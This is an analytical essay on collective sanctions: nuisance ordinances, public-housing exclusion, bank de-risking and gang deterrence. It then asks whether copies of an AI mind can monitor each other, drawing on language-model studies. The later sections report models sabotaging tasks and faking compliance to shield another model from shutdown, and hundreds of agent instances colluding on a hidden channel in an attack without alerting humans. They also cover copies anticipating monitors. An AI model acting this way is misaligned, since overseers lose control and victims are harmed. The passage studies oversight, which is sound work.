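Pakistan kept the Frontier Crimes Regulation for its tribal areas after independence in 1947. The people there were Pakistani citizens, so Article 33 did not protect them from the regulation. In 2011 the government barred officials from arresting an entire tribe and exempted women, children under 16 and people over 65 from arrest under collective responsibility. It also created a more independent system of appeals. Officials could still fine a community when a murder took place there. In 2018 Pakistan replaced the regulation with interim rules and merged the tribal areas into the neighboring province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa.

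## Field evidence from housing, banking and gang enforcement

In peacetime, Article 33 doesn't stop a city from fining a landlord for his tenants' conduct or a housing authority from evicting a grandmother for her grandson's, and such rules are common. Criminologists call the practice third-party policing, because the authorities put pressure on someone who committed no offence to control someone who might. The group is often just a landlord and his tenant, like the employer and employee whom Levinson described as a group of two. American cities adopted some of these rules at different times, so researchers can compare places with and without them, which nobody could do for Tanjong Malim.

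### Nuisance ordinances and calls for help

A nuisance ordinance penalizes a landlord when the police keep coming to his property. About 2,000 American cities have one, according to *Does Third-Party Policing Increase Crime?* (Falcone, 2025). A typical ordinance in Ohio fines the landlord about $1,000 if people call the police to his property three times within ninety days. Kroeger and La Mattina (2024) explain in *Nuisance Ordinances and Domestic Violence* that an owner who doesn't stop the calls can face further fines, lose the property or go to jail. Some ordinances explicitly count calls that report domestic violence.

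Matthew Desmond and Nicol Valdez (2013), in *Unpolicing the Urban Poor*, traced every citation that Milwaukee issued under its ordinance in 2008 and 2009. As Kroeger and La Mattina summarize the results, about a third of the citations followed emergency calls by women reporting abuse. More than 80% of the owners who received such a citation evicted the tenant or threatened to. Some landlords also refused to rent to women they thought likely to suffer abuse, or encouraged them to leave. Marquette Wire, a student newspaper, reports that people in mostly Black neighborhoods were far more likely to receive citations.

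A landlord can do little to restrain a tenant's violent boyfriend, but he can end her lease. Because the ordinance charges him for calls rather than assaults, he is equally well off whether the violence stops, the woman moves out or she stops asking for help. She is the insider who knows about the offence, and she risks her home by reporting it. Arlen's firms avoided collecting evidence for a similar reason, but they were protecting themselves from a fine, whereas this tenant is the victim.

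In 2011 Milwaukee took domestic abuse, stalking and sexual assault off its list of nuisances, according to Marquette Wire. The change protects a caller only if police record her call under one of those headings. The most frequent category in the city had been "trouble with subjects", which could easily cover a fight between partners. *Treating Neighbors as Nuisances* (2018) found that cities also often enforced these ordinances against people in a mental health crisis or seeking help for a drug overdose, and even over basketball games.

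Desmond and Valdez had no comparison cities, so their study can't show whether women suffered more violence. Kroeger and La Mattina looked for an effect in Ohio, where cities adopted 44 ordinances between the early 2000s and 2016. They compared changes in killings by current or former partners across 167 cities. They used killings because the police learn of nearly all of them, whether or not the victim had called. The killings fell, mainly in cities with many renters, although critics of the ordinances had feared a rise. Kroeger and La Mattina suggest that the ordinances may deter some abusers or break up relationships before they become deadly.

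The finding rests on few deaths. In Falcone's data, the average Ohio city had about 27,000 residents and 0.24 murders a year per 10,000 people, or about two murders every three years, and partners commit only some of them. Kroeger and La Mattina checked whether people had moved away or the police had changed how they classified killings, and found no sign of either. Reports of nonfatal assaults also fell, but they acknowledge that this is harder to interpret, because reports would also fall if victims were afraid to come forward.

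Two studies of California, by Emily Moss and Aria Golestani, found that emergency calls fell after cities adopted nuisance ordinances. Moss also found that more people in those cities described themselves as victims of violence. Kroeger and La Mattina reply that those ordinances mostly targeted noise and parties and rarely led to evictions. This may explain why the studies disagree about violence, but it also means that calls fell even under milder rules. So the evidence that nuisance ordinances keep people from calling the police is stronger than the evidence about what happens to them afterwards.

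### Where evicted tenants go

Falcone measured harm outside the landlord's property. He followed 246 Ohio cities from 2000 to 2014, 39 of which had an ordinance by the end, and compared changes in crime in the cities that adopted one with changes in the others. Burglaries rose by 18% and vehicle thefts by 28% relative to the comparison cities, or about 31 more of these crimes a year in a city of average size. The increase lasted five years. Formal evictions rose by 16% to 23%, about a year before the crimes did.

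He thinks homelessness connects the two. Landlords who fear a fine evict tenants, screen applicants more strictly or raise rents, and some people who lose their homes then break into empty buildings or steal cars to sleep in. The increase appeared only in cities without a homeless shelter and was larger in fall and winter. Murder, robbery, assault and drug arrests did not change significantly. If Falcone is right, the ordinances cause over-exclusion, since landlords avoid fines by excluding tenants and other people in the city have their cars stolen as a result.

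Falcone found no rise in crime before cities adopted the ordinances, which suggests they weren't responding to rising crime. Legal scholars think the cities were reacting to a perceived increase in drug crime. Other policies introduced at the same time could also explain the result, though they would probably have affected other crimes too.

The size of the effect is much less certain. His estimates are compatible with an increase in burglary of anywhere from 1% to 35%. They also imply about 11 extra crimes and 8 extra court-ordered evictions a year for every 10,000 residents, or more than one crime per eviction, although most people who lose their homes steal nothing. Informal evictions, people evicted in earlier years and applicants whom landlords turned away might explain a ratio this high. If they don't, the true effect on crime is probably near the bottom of the range. Some of the extra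 burglaries may also have been trespassing, because the police sometimes record a break-in for shelter as a burglary.

Falcone had no direct count of homeless people, so he relied on indirect signs such as arrests for vagrancy, loitering and public drunkenness. The rise in loitering arrests appears only after he removes the highest quarter of the values, and he calls that result very suggestive at best.

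Some tenants whom cautious landlords reject find housing elsewhere. *Neighborhoods of Last Resort*, a study of Milwaukee, found that landlords who screened tenants loosely, filed for eviction often and neglected their buildings concentrated crime at particular properties. A cautious landlord's refusal may therefore send a risky tenant to a landlord who will not monitor them.

### One-strike eviction

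Since 1988, federal law has required public housing leases to let the housing authority evict a tenant if anyone in the household, or a guest, commits a drug offence. President Clinton made the rule famous in 1996 with the phrase "one strike and you're out" (Congressional Research Service, 2002). *Protecting Tenants Without Preemption* explains that the rule also covers private landlords whose tenants receive federal housing assistance.

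Four tenants in Oakland, California, challenged the eviction rule. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Housing and Urban Development v. Rucker* (2002), the housing authority had tried to evict William Lee and Barbara Hill because their grandsons smoked marijuana in the parking lot. It had tried to evict Pearlie Rucker because her daughter had cocaine three blocks from home, and Herman Walker because his caregiver and two other people had cocaine in his apartment three times in two months. The authority had warned Walker after the first two times. The tenants argued that Congress had not meant to allow the eviction of people who knew nothing about the drugs.

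All eight justices who took part ruled against them. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the law covered any drug-related activity by a household member or guest, whether or not the tenant knew about it. He did not consider this absurd, because "strict liability maximizes deterrence and eases enforcement difficulties". The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that tenants would deny knowing about the drugs and that a housing authority could rarely prove otherwise. Garlington had the same problem at Fort Reno, and the ruling solves it by making the tenant's knowledge irrelevant. Even the Frontier Crimes Regulation let a village defend itself by showing that it could not have prevented the crime.

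Rehnquist gave a second reason, that a tenant who cannot control a relative's crimes is a danger to the neighbors. This doesn't fit well with the first reason, deterrence. The threat of eviction deters only if the tenant can influence her relative. If she can't, evicting her removes the household but doesn't help other tenants in her position control their relatives. The Oakland authority seems to have cared mostly about removing the offender, since it dropped its case against Rucker once her daughter was in jail.

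The court also pointed out that the tenants had signed leases containing the clause. But unlike the Grameen borrowers, a poor family in Oakland had little choice, because Congress required the clause in every public housing lease.

### Giving up a relative to keep the apartment

New York's housing authority (NYCHA) often offers families an alternative to eviction called permanent exclusion (NYCHA, 2017). The family keeps its lease, but the relative who caused the trouble may not live in or visit the apartment. This resembles Roman surrender, except that nobody takes charge of the relative afterwards.

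City & State (2015) described a young man named Davon, who had not been on his father's lease since he was 16. NYCHA began to evict his parents after he was arrested twice, once in a case that led to two days of community service and once for smuggling contraband into a prison. His mother did not know she was entitled to legal help and met the authority's lawyer without one. The lawyer told her she could keep the apartment if she never let Davon in and accepted regular inspections. Cole (2020), in *Permanently Excluded*, estimates that the authority excludes hundreds of residents a year in this way. She objects that the excluded person receives no notice of the case and no chance to contest it.

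Families do not always keep these promises. The New York City Department of Investigation called the enforcement of exclusions "essentially toothless" and said offenders often returned without consequences. Its report urged the authority to prosecute households that repeatedly let offenders back in. The Institute for Justice and Opportunity replied that the investigators had often treated an address given at an arrest as proof of residence. People without stable housing often give a relative's address because mail reaches them there. The investigators may therefore have counted some homeless people as living secretly with their families, but their criticism of understaffed inspections doesn't depend on that count.

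Relatives coming home from prison face a similar problem even if they have committed no new offence. *An Evaluation of the New York City Housing Authority's Family Reentry Pilot* (Smith, Bae and colleagues, 2017) reports that NYCHA could bar people for three to six years after their release, depending on the conviction. Newark, New Jersey, imposed 99-year bans for certain violent crimes. Some people moved in with their families anyway, which exposed the whole household to eviction, so the family had to hide them every day.

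In November 2013, NYCHA and its partners began a pilot program to let 150 people return to their families legally, with help from social service organizations. It took more than a year to enroll the first ten. Some families suspected that the authority was using the program to find unauthorized residents and evict their relatives. In a small example of over-deterrence, some applicants who weren't accepted avoided even visiting their families in public housing, although the rules didn't require them to stay away.

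By March 2017, very few participants had a new conviction. The program selected them from among applicants and gave them help with work and drug treatment as well as a home. Smith and colleagues also had no comparison group, so the result can't show the effect of the housing itself. The Vera Institute of Justice, which employed them, had helped create the pilot, though a separate team evaluated it. The result shows that a housing authority can admit and monitor some people it would normally exclude without an obvious increase in crime.

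According to a journal article published by HUD, the federal housing department, there is no evidence that excluding people with convictions makes housing safer. This may partly reflect a lack of good studies. The harm to the people excluded is easier to see. Formerly incarcerated people move about 2.6 times a year on average (Baumel 2026). The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Housing Access for Formerly Incarcerated and Convicted People* (2026) reports that people who have been to prison once are seven times more likely than the general public to experience homelessness. Neither figure isolates the effect of public housing rules, since poverty, addiction and private landlords' background checks also contribute. In 2015, HUD told housing authorities that it did not require one-strike policies (Office of Justice Programs, *Opening Doors, Returning Home*).

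### Banks that drop whole classes of customers

Banks in most countries must identify their customers, look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions. Banks that don't can face large penalties. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay U.S. authorities about $1.9 billion, partly because drug traffickers had moved money through its accounts. Some banks have responded by closing accounts for entire categories of customer, such as money transfer firms, without judging each customer's risk, a practice regulators call de-risking.

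The U.S. Government Accountability Office (2018), in *Bank Secrecy Act*, surveyed banks along the Mexican border. It estimated that 80% of them closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. The same share limited or refused accounts to customers considered high-risk because those customers attracted extra regulatory scrutiny. It also found that U.S. counties with a higher risk of money laundering were more likely to lose bank branches, as were urban, younger and richer counties.

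These figures don't show how many closures were mistakes. Banks often closed accounts on which they had already reported suspicious activity, as regulators might want them to. The second finding is better evidence of over-exclusion, because it concerns customers whom banks turned away to avoid scrutiny. But a survey records the reasons banks give, and a bank may prefer to blame a regulator for a decision it made to save money.

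The U.S. Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers, and found that those most affected included small and medium-sized money transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries. But profitability and liability are hard to separate, because a bank's profit on an account depends on the cost of monitoring it and on the possible penalty. A large oil company is worth that expense, but a small firm that sends migrants' wages to Somalia may not be, even if every transfer is honest.

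A bank has only a limited insider advantage in monitoring a money transfer firm, because it can see the firm send one large sum abroad but not the hundreds of people whose money makes up that sum or the families who receive it. The transfer firm knows them better, so when the bank closes the firm's account, the regulator loses some information about the senders. The Treasury warned that de-risking can push transactions out of the regulated financial system. A sender who turns to an unlicensed broker or a cash courier is harder to trace, and the bank that closed the account pays nothing if the money reaches a criminal.

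Researchers have trouble measuring that loss because unlicensed brokers don't publish accounts. Falcone could at least count stolen cars.

### The threat to the whole gang

In the early 1990s Boston had a wave of youth homicides. Researchers at Harvard, working with the police, estimated that about 1,300 members of 61 gangs, fewer than 1% of the city's young people, were responsible for at least 60% of the killings. In 1996 the police, prosecutors, probation officers, social workers and clergy began Operation Ceasefire. They met gang members in person and told them that if anyone in a gang killed someone, every agency would focus on the whole gang. The agencies would serve old warrants, enforce probation conditions, shut down drug sales and seek federal charges. The program also offered gang members help with jobs, schooling and drug treatment. Criminologists call this approach focused deterrence.

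The threatened collective sanction is unusual in that the authorities punish each member for his own offences, such as selling drugs or breaking probation, but choose to do so because another member killed someone. A member with no offences of his own escapes most of the penalty, provided the police are right about who belongs to the gang and what he did. The gang can also comply easily, since its members need only stop shooting people, not stop selling drugs or give the police a name. The turnover probability therefore matters less than it did at Fort Brown.

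*Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence* (Braga, Kennedy and colleagues, 2001) found that the average monthly number of homicide victims aged 24 and under fell 63%, from 3.5 to 1.3, after the program began. Reports of shots fired fell 32% and gun assaults fell 25%. The drop in homicides was unusual compared with trends in other cities.

However, youth homicide was falling across the United States at the time. *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?* (Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer, 2005) compared Boston's decline with those of other large cities and found no statistically significant difference, partly because Boston had few killings to begin with.

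Boston let the program lapse around 2000 and revived it in 2007. *Deterring Gang-Involved Gun Violence* (Braga, Hureau and Papachristos, 2014) matched gangs in the city that received the warning with similar gangs that did not, and found that shootings involving the warned gangs fell by 31% relative to the others. Because all the gangs were in Boston, a national or citywide trend can't explain the difference. But the police chose which gangs to warn, and they tend to act when violence is at its worst, after which it often subsides by itself. Matching gangs on their earlier shootings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

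Braga, Apel and Welsh (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Focused Deterrence on Gang Violence*, also found that shootings fell by 24% among gangs that had not received the warning but were rivals or allies of gangs that had. These gangs may have heard about the threat, or rivals may have fired less because they had fewer attacks to avenge. If some comparison gangs were also affected, the 31% figure may be too low.

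In a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which compiles research on social policy, Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019) examined 24 evaluations of focused deterrence, half of them of programs aimed at gangs or similar groups. Most reported less crime. The average standardized effect, which allows comparison between studies with different outcomes, was 0.38. It was 0.19, small by convention, among studies with carefully matched comparison groups and 0.70 among those with weaker comparisons. None was a randomized experiment. Supporters reply that a city can't easily assign its gangs at random and that the better studies still found a reduction. This is fair, but the gap between 0.19 and 0.70 is a reason to doubt that another city would repeat Boston's 63% reduction.

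The studies also don't show that gang members restrained each other. A member may have decided for himself that a shooting was too risky, accepted a job, or gone to prison. In August 1996, federal and local authorities arrested many members of one Boston gang, the Intervale Posse. The arrests would have reduced violence even if the others had ignored the warnings. The evaluations tested the whole program together, so to isolate the effect of the group threat, a city would have to give some gangs the warnings and services without it.

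### What the threatened party can get rid of

| Rule | Who can monitor | Cost of exclusion to the threatened party | What the enforcer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance ordinance | Tenants know most, but their calls count against them | An eviction and a search for a new tenant | Police calls to the address |
| One-strike eviction | Close relatives, though a frail tenant may have no control | Little money, but the loss of a child or grandchild | Offences by household members and guests |
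| Bank liability | The bank sees payments but often not their purpose | Almost nothing for a small customer | Offences through the bank's accounts |
| Focused deterrence | Gang members, with police watching too | Losing an ally, with no guarantee that the police will stop linking him to the gang | Shootings by the gang, and violence across the city |

A landlord or a bank can end its liability by sending a letter, and has little reason to care what happens to the person it excludes. In both cases, there are signs that exclusion moved some of the harm elsewhere. In housing, families' affection for their relatives makes exclusion less likely but concealment more likely, which may be why so many families in New York seem to have let relatives back in despite the risk of eviction.

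A gang might also try to save itself by disowning a reckless member. NYCHA accepts a family's signed agreement to exclude a relative and then struggles to check the apartment, but police in a program like Ceasefire decide for themselves who belongs to a gang, using arrests, informants and observation. They also keep counting the former member's shootings, because they aim to reduce violence across the city rather than at one address. The evaluations did not record whether any gang tried disowning a member.

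## Whether copies of one mind know enough to police each other

A landlord or a bank often knows too little about the people it answers for to restrain them, so it gets rid of them. Copies of one digital mind look like much better monitors, since each can guess what another would do by asking what it would do itself. But the insider advantage is really several advantages, and copying provides only some of them. To police another copy well, a monitor has to

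- know the other copy's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act and what would tempt it
- see what it does
- have the power to stop it
- make errors that are independent of its errors.

### What copying gives a monitor

At the moment of splitting, a copy knows the others' dispositions as well as it knows its own. That knowledge may be poor, since people often misjudge how they would act under pressure, and digital minds might too. It also goes out of date. If one copy spends a year negotiating contracts while another answers abusive emails, the negotiator remembers what both were like before the split, but doesn't know how a year of abuse has changed its twin. It may not notice that its knowledge is outdated, because their shared memories still feel like good evidence.

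A copy that wants to cheat can use the same knowledge to work out where a monitor would look, by asking where it would look itself.

Copies running on different servers can see no more of each other's actions than strangers can, whereas the soldiers at Fort Brown slept in the same barracks. To monitor another copy, a copy needs access to logs, messages or a shared workspace, and whoever grants that access could also grant it to an outside inspector. The copy may notice something odd in a log sooner than the inspector would, because it knows how it would have done the job, but this advantage fades as the copies diverge.

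A copy's power to stop an offence also depends on its permissions. If it is allowed to pause the others, it can stop them however little it resembles them. Without that permission it can only argue, even if it is an exact twin. Just after the split, arguing may not achieve much, because the monitor has no arguments the offender hasn't already considered. Later it will have new arguments but know less about which of them will work.

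Of what copies need to police each other, only independence improves with time. Copies that have just split have the same false beliefs and overlook the same things. As they diverge, one may learn something that corrects an old mistake, but only on subjects where their experiences differ, and the mistake remains in any copy that never learns the truth. So divergence makes a copy better at catching another's mistakes, though worse at predicting what the other will do.

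### Where the deviance comes from

A copy may break a rule because of something in the original mind or something that happened to the copy later. Either cause makes monitoring difficult for another member of the clan.

If the cause of a violation was there before the copies split, the monitor has it too. The cause may be a mistake, as when every copy misreads the same tax rule and none sees anything to report. It may also be a motive, as when every copy believes that a safety rule is pointless and that breaking it is justified. A collective penalty cannot help with a shared mistake, because a threat doesn't make anyone notice it.

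Whether mutual monitoring helps when copies share a motive depends on what they want. Suppose an offence brings in 100 and the enforcer then fines each of ten copies 20. If each copy cares only about itself, the offender is 80 ahead and the other nine lose 20 each, so they have a reason to stop it. But if the offence advances a cause that all ten value at 100, every copy is 80 ahead and none has a reason to interfere. The enforcer would have to raise the fine above 100 to give the monitors a reason, and a fine that large would have deterred the offender anyway. Mutual monitoring adds nothing in this case, because copies with the same impersonal aim all weigh the offence against the fine in the same way.

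If the deviance comes from later experience, the monitor is more likely to disapprove of it but less likely to predict it. Someone may have talked one copy into fraud over several months. The copy monitoring it asks itself whether it would commit fraud, correctly answers no, and wrongly concludes that the other copy wouldn't either. A stranger would not have had this reason to trust the other copy.

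Copies should be most useful as monitors in a case between these two, where they all share a weakness but only one is in a situation that brings it out. A man who knows that he drinks when he is lonely may recognize the signs in his brother before anyone else does. Similarly, a copy that knows it gives in to flattery could warn the others about a flattering customer while not being flattered itself. This depends on the copies knowing their own weaknesses.

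A clan could investigate the cause of an offence by saving a copy at the split and later putting it in the offender's situation. If the saved copy offends too, the cause is probably something all the copies share. One trial would rarely be enough. If the shared weakness leads to an offence one time in a hundred, the clan would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing one. Nobody could run such a test on the 25th Infantry, but an outside enforcer who had the saved copy could run it on a clan. This weakens the argument that only insiders know what a member is likely to do.

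### Ten monitors or one

Suppose ten copies watch an eleventh, and each notices half of all offences. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten miss an offence is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so together they catch 99.9%. If their judgments are perfectly correlated, they all notice the same offences, so together they catch 50%, the same as one monitor.

Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that, with probability c, all the copies judge a case identically, and that otherwise each judges it independently. The correlation between any two copies is then c, and the ten monitors catch

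c × 50% + (1 − c) × 99.9%.

This assumes that the monitors' errors are independent of the offender's, which is reasonable if the offender knows that it is breaking a rule. But if the offender breaks rules only when it fails to recognize an act as an offence, any monitor that judges the case identically will miss the offence too. The monitors then catch only (1 − c) × 99.9% of these offences.

| Correlation (c) | Deliberate offences caught | Unwitting offences caught |
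|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.24 | 88% | 76% |
| 0.37 | 81% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

(The two middle values come from measurements on language models, described below.)

Adding monitors hardly helps once their errors are correlated. At a correlation of c = 0.37, a hundred copies would catch 81.5% of deliberate offences, about the same as ten. These figures assume that copies share their errors either completely or not at all. If they share them partially, ten monitors with the same correlation might catch about 89%.

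Correlated errors also make accusations less informative. Suppose the enforcer knows that one of ten copies broke a rule and initially suspects each equally. Each witness accuses a guilty copy half the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. One accusation raises the chance that the accused is guilty to about 53%, and three independent accusations raise it to about 99%. If the three witnesses are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 53%. An enforcer who treats a clan's unanimous accusation as strong evidence could easily punish the wrong copy.

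### Whether a language model can predict itself

Nobody has copied a mind in the full sense, but companies run many instances of the same large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, at once. The instances share their weights, the numbers set in training, and differ only in the text each has received and produced. Researchers can therefore use them to test some of the four abilities, at least in a limited form.

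In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. They asked a model how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether its answer would be an even number or whether it would choose the option that made more money. Then they gave the same model the prompt in a separate session and compared its answer with the prediction, so one instance was in effect predicting another.

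The researchers first trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, because without this training its predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. They also trained a second model on the same examples, so that it had the same outside evidence about the first. They then tested both on types of prompt that neither had seen in training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

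| Model whose behavior they predicted | Its own accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (made by Meta) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o (made by OpenAI) | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general capability can't explain the gap. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior did not close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

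*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of test. Two models trained on different data may predict each other poorly because of that difference, in which case the gap doesn't prove that either one introspects. The wider debate is still open. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites works ranging from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel.

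On these tasks, a copy predicted another copy better than a different model could, by 13 to 17 percentage points, and that advantage is what matters to an enforcer. For mutual monitoring, it makes little difference whether the model did this by examining itself or because it resembles itself. The more serious limit is that even the better predictor was wrong more than half the time about such simple matters as the second letter of an answer.

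The advantage also disappeared when the behavior tested was closest to a character flaw. Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user asks whether they are sure. After training, Llama predicted whether it would do this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, reached 76.5%. A company that trained an outside model this way would not need to threaten Llama's other instances to learn about this weakness.

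The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict something about a longer response, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favorable or what they would name the main character of a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by silently producing the beginning of its answer, which would work for one word but not for a page. Most offences that an enforcer cares about, such as embezzlement, take many steps.

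One experiment by Binder and colleagues resembles two copies diverging. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from a different company, Anthropic, which changed how it answered some other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions about itself matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. The old version can stand for a twin that never had the extra training. If the retrained model had used its predictions about itself to predict this twin, it would have been right only about a fifth of the time on the prompts where the two differed. But they asked it only about itself, and it might have done better if asked about its earlier version.

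They also tested whether learning to predict itself made a model better at coordinating with its own instances, and saw no clear improvement. Copies that could coordinate without communicating would be hard for an enforcer to catch, so this result is somewhat reassuring, but only for models from 2024.

### Judges that favor similar models

Companies already use language models to grade the work of other models. Panickssery and others found in 2024 that these graders favor text they wrote themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders also favor models that resemble them in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

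Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models are by how much their mistakes overlap beyond chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the simplest version of the measure is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how confident each model was.

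Nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions showed each model's actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

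Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this arises because better models resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. They could not prove that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less like its judge without also changing its capability.

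A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so if it shares a model's mistaken belief, it will mark the mistake as correct. This is another example of the shared fault, and it suggests that a copy could approve another copy's wrongdoing in good faith, even without any loyalty to it.

Similarity influenced the larger judges less, and their scores followed real accuracy more closely. But Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, even when different developers made them. Better judges may therefore be fairer to models unlike themselves and still miss more of the same things as other capable models.

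### How alike the errors are

Two studies measured how much independent evidence a panel of such judges provides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families gave only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single judge, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

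These judges were different models, so copies should do worse. The nearest thing to copies was a pair of judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that developed from the same kind of model by the same method and differed only in the random numbers used during training. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A common formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n judges whose errors have correlation r is

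n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With ten judges and r at 0.37, this gives 2.3. However many judges join the panel, it can't exceed 1/0.37, or 2.7.

These two judges had learned separately from the training examples, so they were more like copies that had diverged slightly than copies that had just split. Two instances with the same weights and instructions would probably share more errors, though random variation in their answers would keep them from agreeing perfectly. The studies also measured how well judges chose between answers or interpreted sentences, and nobody knows whether the correlation would be the same for noticing fraud.

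The members of a mixed panel were also far from independent of each other. Replacing near copies with different models lowers the correlation only from about 0.37 to 0.24, which in the table above raises the share of deliberate offences caught from 81% to 88%, and of unwitting offences from 63% to 76%. So an enforcer who replaced some of a clan's monitors with other models would catch somewhat more offences, but would lose the copies' better knowledge of each other's dispositions.

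### Whether models protect or report each other

A monitor that notices an offence must also be willing to act on it. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave AI models an ordinary task that, if completed, would cause another model to be shut down. According to Fortune (2026), all seven models in their working paper acted to protect the other model. A later version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports the same result for all eight models it covers. The models' tactics included deliberately making errors, changing system settings to prevent the shutdown, and pretending to go along with their instructions.

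No user had asked for any of this. If a clan's monitors behaved this way, they would hide a deviant copy whenever they expected an enforcer to delete it, much as New York families hid relatives whom the housing authority had excluded. But the fact that all eight models misbehaved doesn't tell us how common the behavior is, because a model that misbehaves in some tests may still do its job in most of them. The task also threatened only the other model. Under a collective sanction, the monitor would also lose something by protecting the offender, and these tests don't show how much that would change its behavior.

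*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) examines whether an assistant reports messages it comes across from other AI agents when nobody has asked it to watch them. It contrasts this with *The Sentinel's Dilemma*, in which an agent ordered to spy on others found their hidden channel and reported that they were coordinating. It also mentions work in which Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, warned its user about planted instructions, sometimes failing to finish its task as a result. Models will therefore report in some circumstances, but an agent ordered to spy is more like a hired inspector than the group members a collective sanction relies on, who must decide to speak up without orders.

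### The Hugging Face incident

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, many instances of OpenAI's models joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the instances apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal research model, which makes this the largest recorded case in which near-identical agents had the opportunity to restrain each other.

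| What agents did | How many |
|---|---|
| Exchanged messages on the unauthorized board | About 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Were already established on the board when the attack began | 533, of which over 90% quickly joined |
| Considered alerting a human | 3 to 6 |
| Alerted a human | None found |

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part. For ethical reasons, another vetoed a proposal to email an outsider, and the proposing agent obeyed. So one agent could restrain another, but agents rarely tried, even though many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

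Agents with the same weights and similar information tend to reach the same decision, so a large number of them offers much less protection against secrecy than the same number of different people would. People often assume that a secret known to hundreds can't last because somebody will talk, but this relies on each person deciding independently. If each of the 700 participants had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that nobody would do so would have been less than one in a thousand.

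The case can't show that the agents stayed silent because they were copies. Wijk and colleagues had no comparison group of different models, which might also have joined in. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, those that found the board were not typical, since most had been looking for a way to cheat on a task they could not complete honestly. Some of those that considered alerting a human saw no way to do it. Nobody had threatened the agents with a penalty for what the others did, so their silence is not evidence that a collective threat would have failed.

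The counts are also approximate. The records were too long for people to read in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, to search them. They found that the model made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators in this position need at least some checks by people or by an unrelated model.

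### How far language models can stand for copied minds

Instances of a language model are a reasonable stand-in for a clan of copies that split a few hours or days ago. They begin identical and diverge only through what each one reads and writes. They usually lose that experience when the session ends, whereas a copied mind that lived for years would accumulate memories, skills and grudges. Retraining a model on 1,000 examples, as Binder and colleagues did, changes it permanently, but it is a poor substitute for a year of different work.

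The results on correlated errors are the most likely to carry over from language models to digital copies of a person, because any two minds with a common origin will share some mistakes. The size of the correlation could be very different, though. Companies train many language models on much the same text, which makes even unrelated models alike. Two copies of one person would differ from a stranger far more than two Llamas differ from GPT-4o, so replacing a few of the clan's monitors with strangers might help more than it does with language models.

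The results on self-prediction are harder to apply to copied human minds. Binder and colleagues had to teach the models to predict themselves, and the models answered without time to reason. A copied human mind would have decades of experience of its own habits and could think before answering. It would probably do better than the models at predicting its twin's decision about a bribe. On trivial details, such as the second letter of its next word, it might predict no better than Llama.

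The findings on loyalty are the least transferable from AI models to copies of human minds. Developers shape how a model treats other models and could train it to report them, so the results on models protecting other models reflect the training of particular models in 2025 and 2026. A copy of a human mind would already have its own attachments. It might feel closer to another copy than to anyone else, or resent it as a rival for the same house and spouse.

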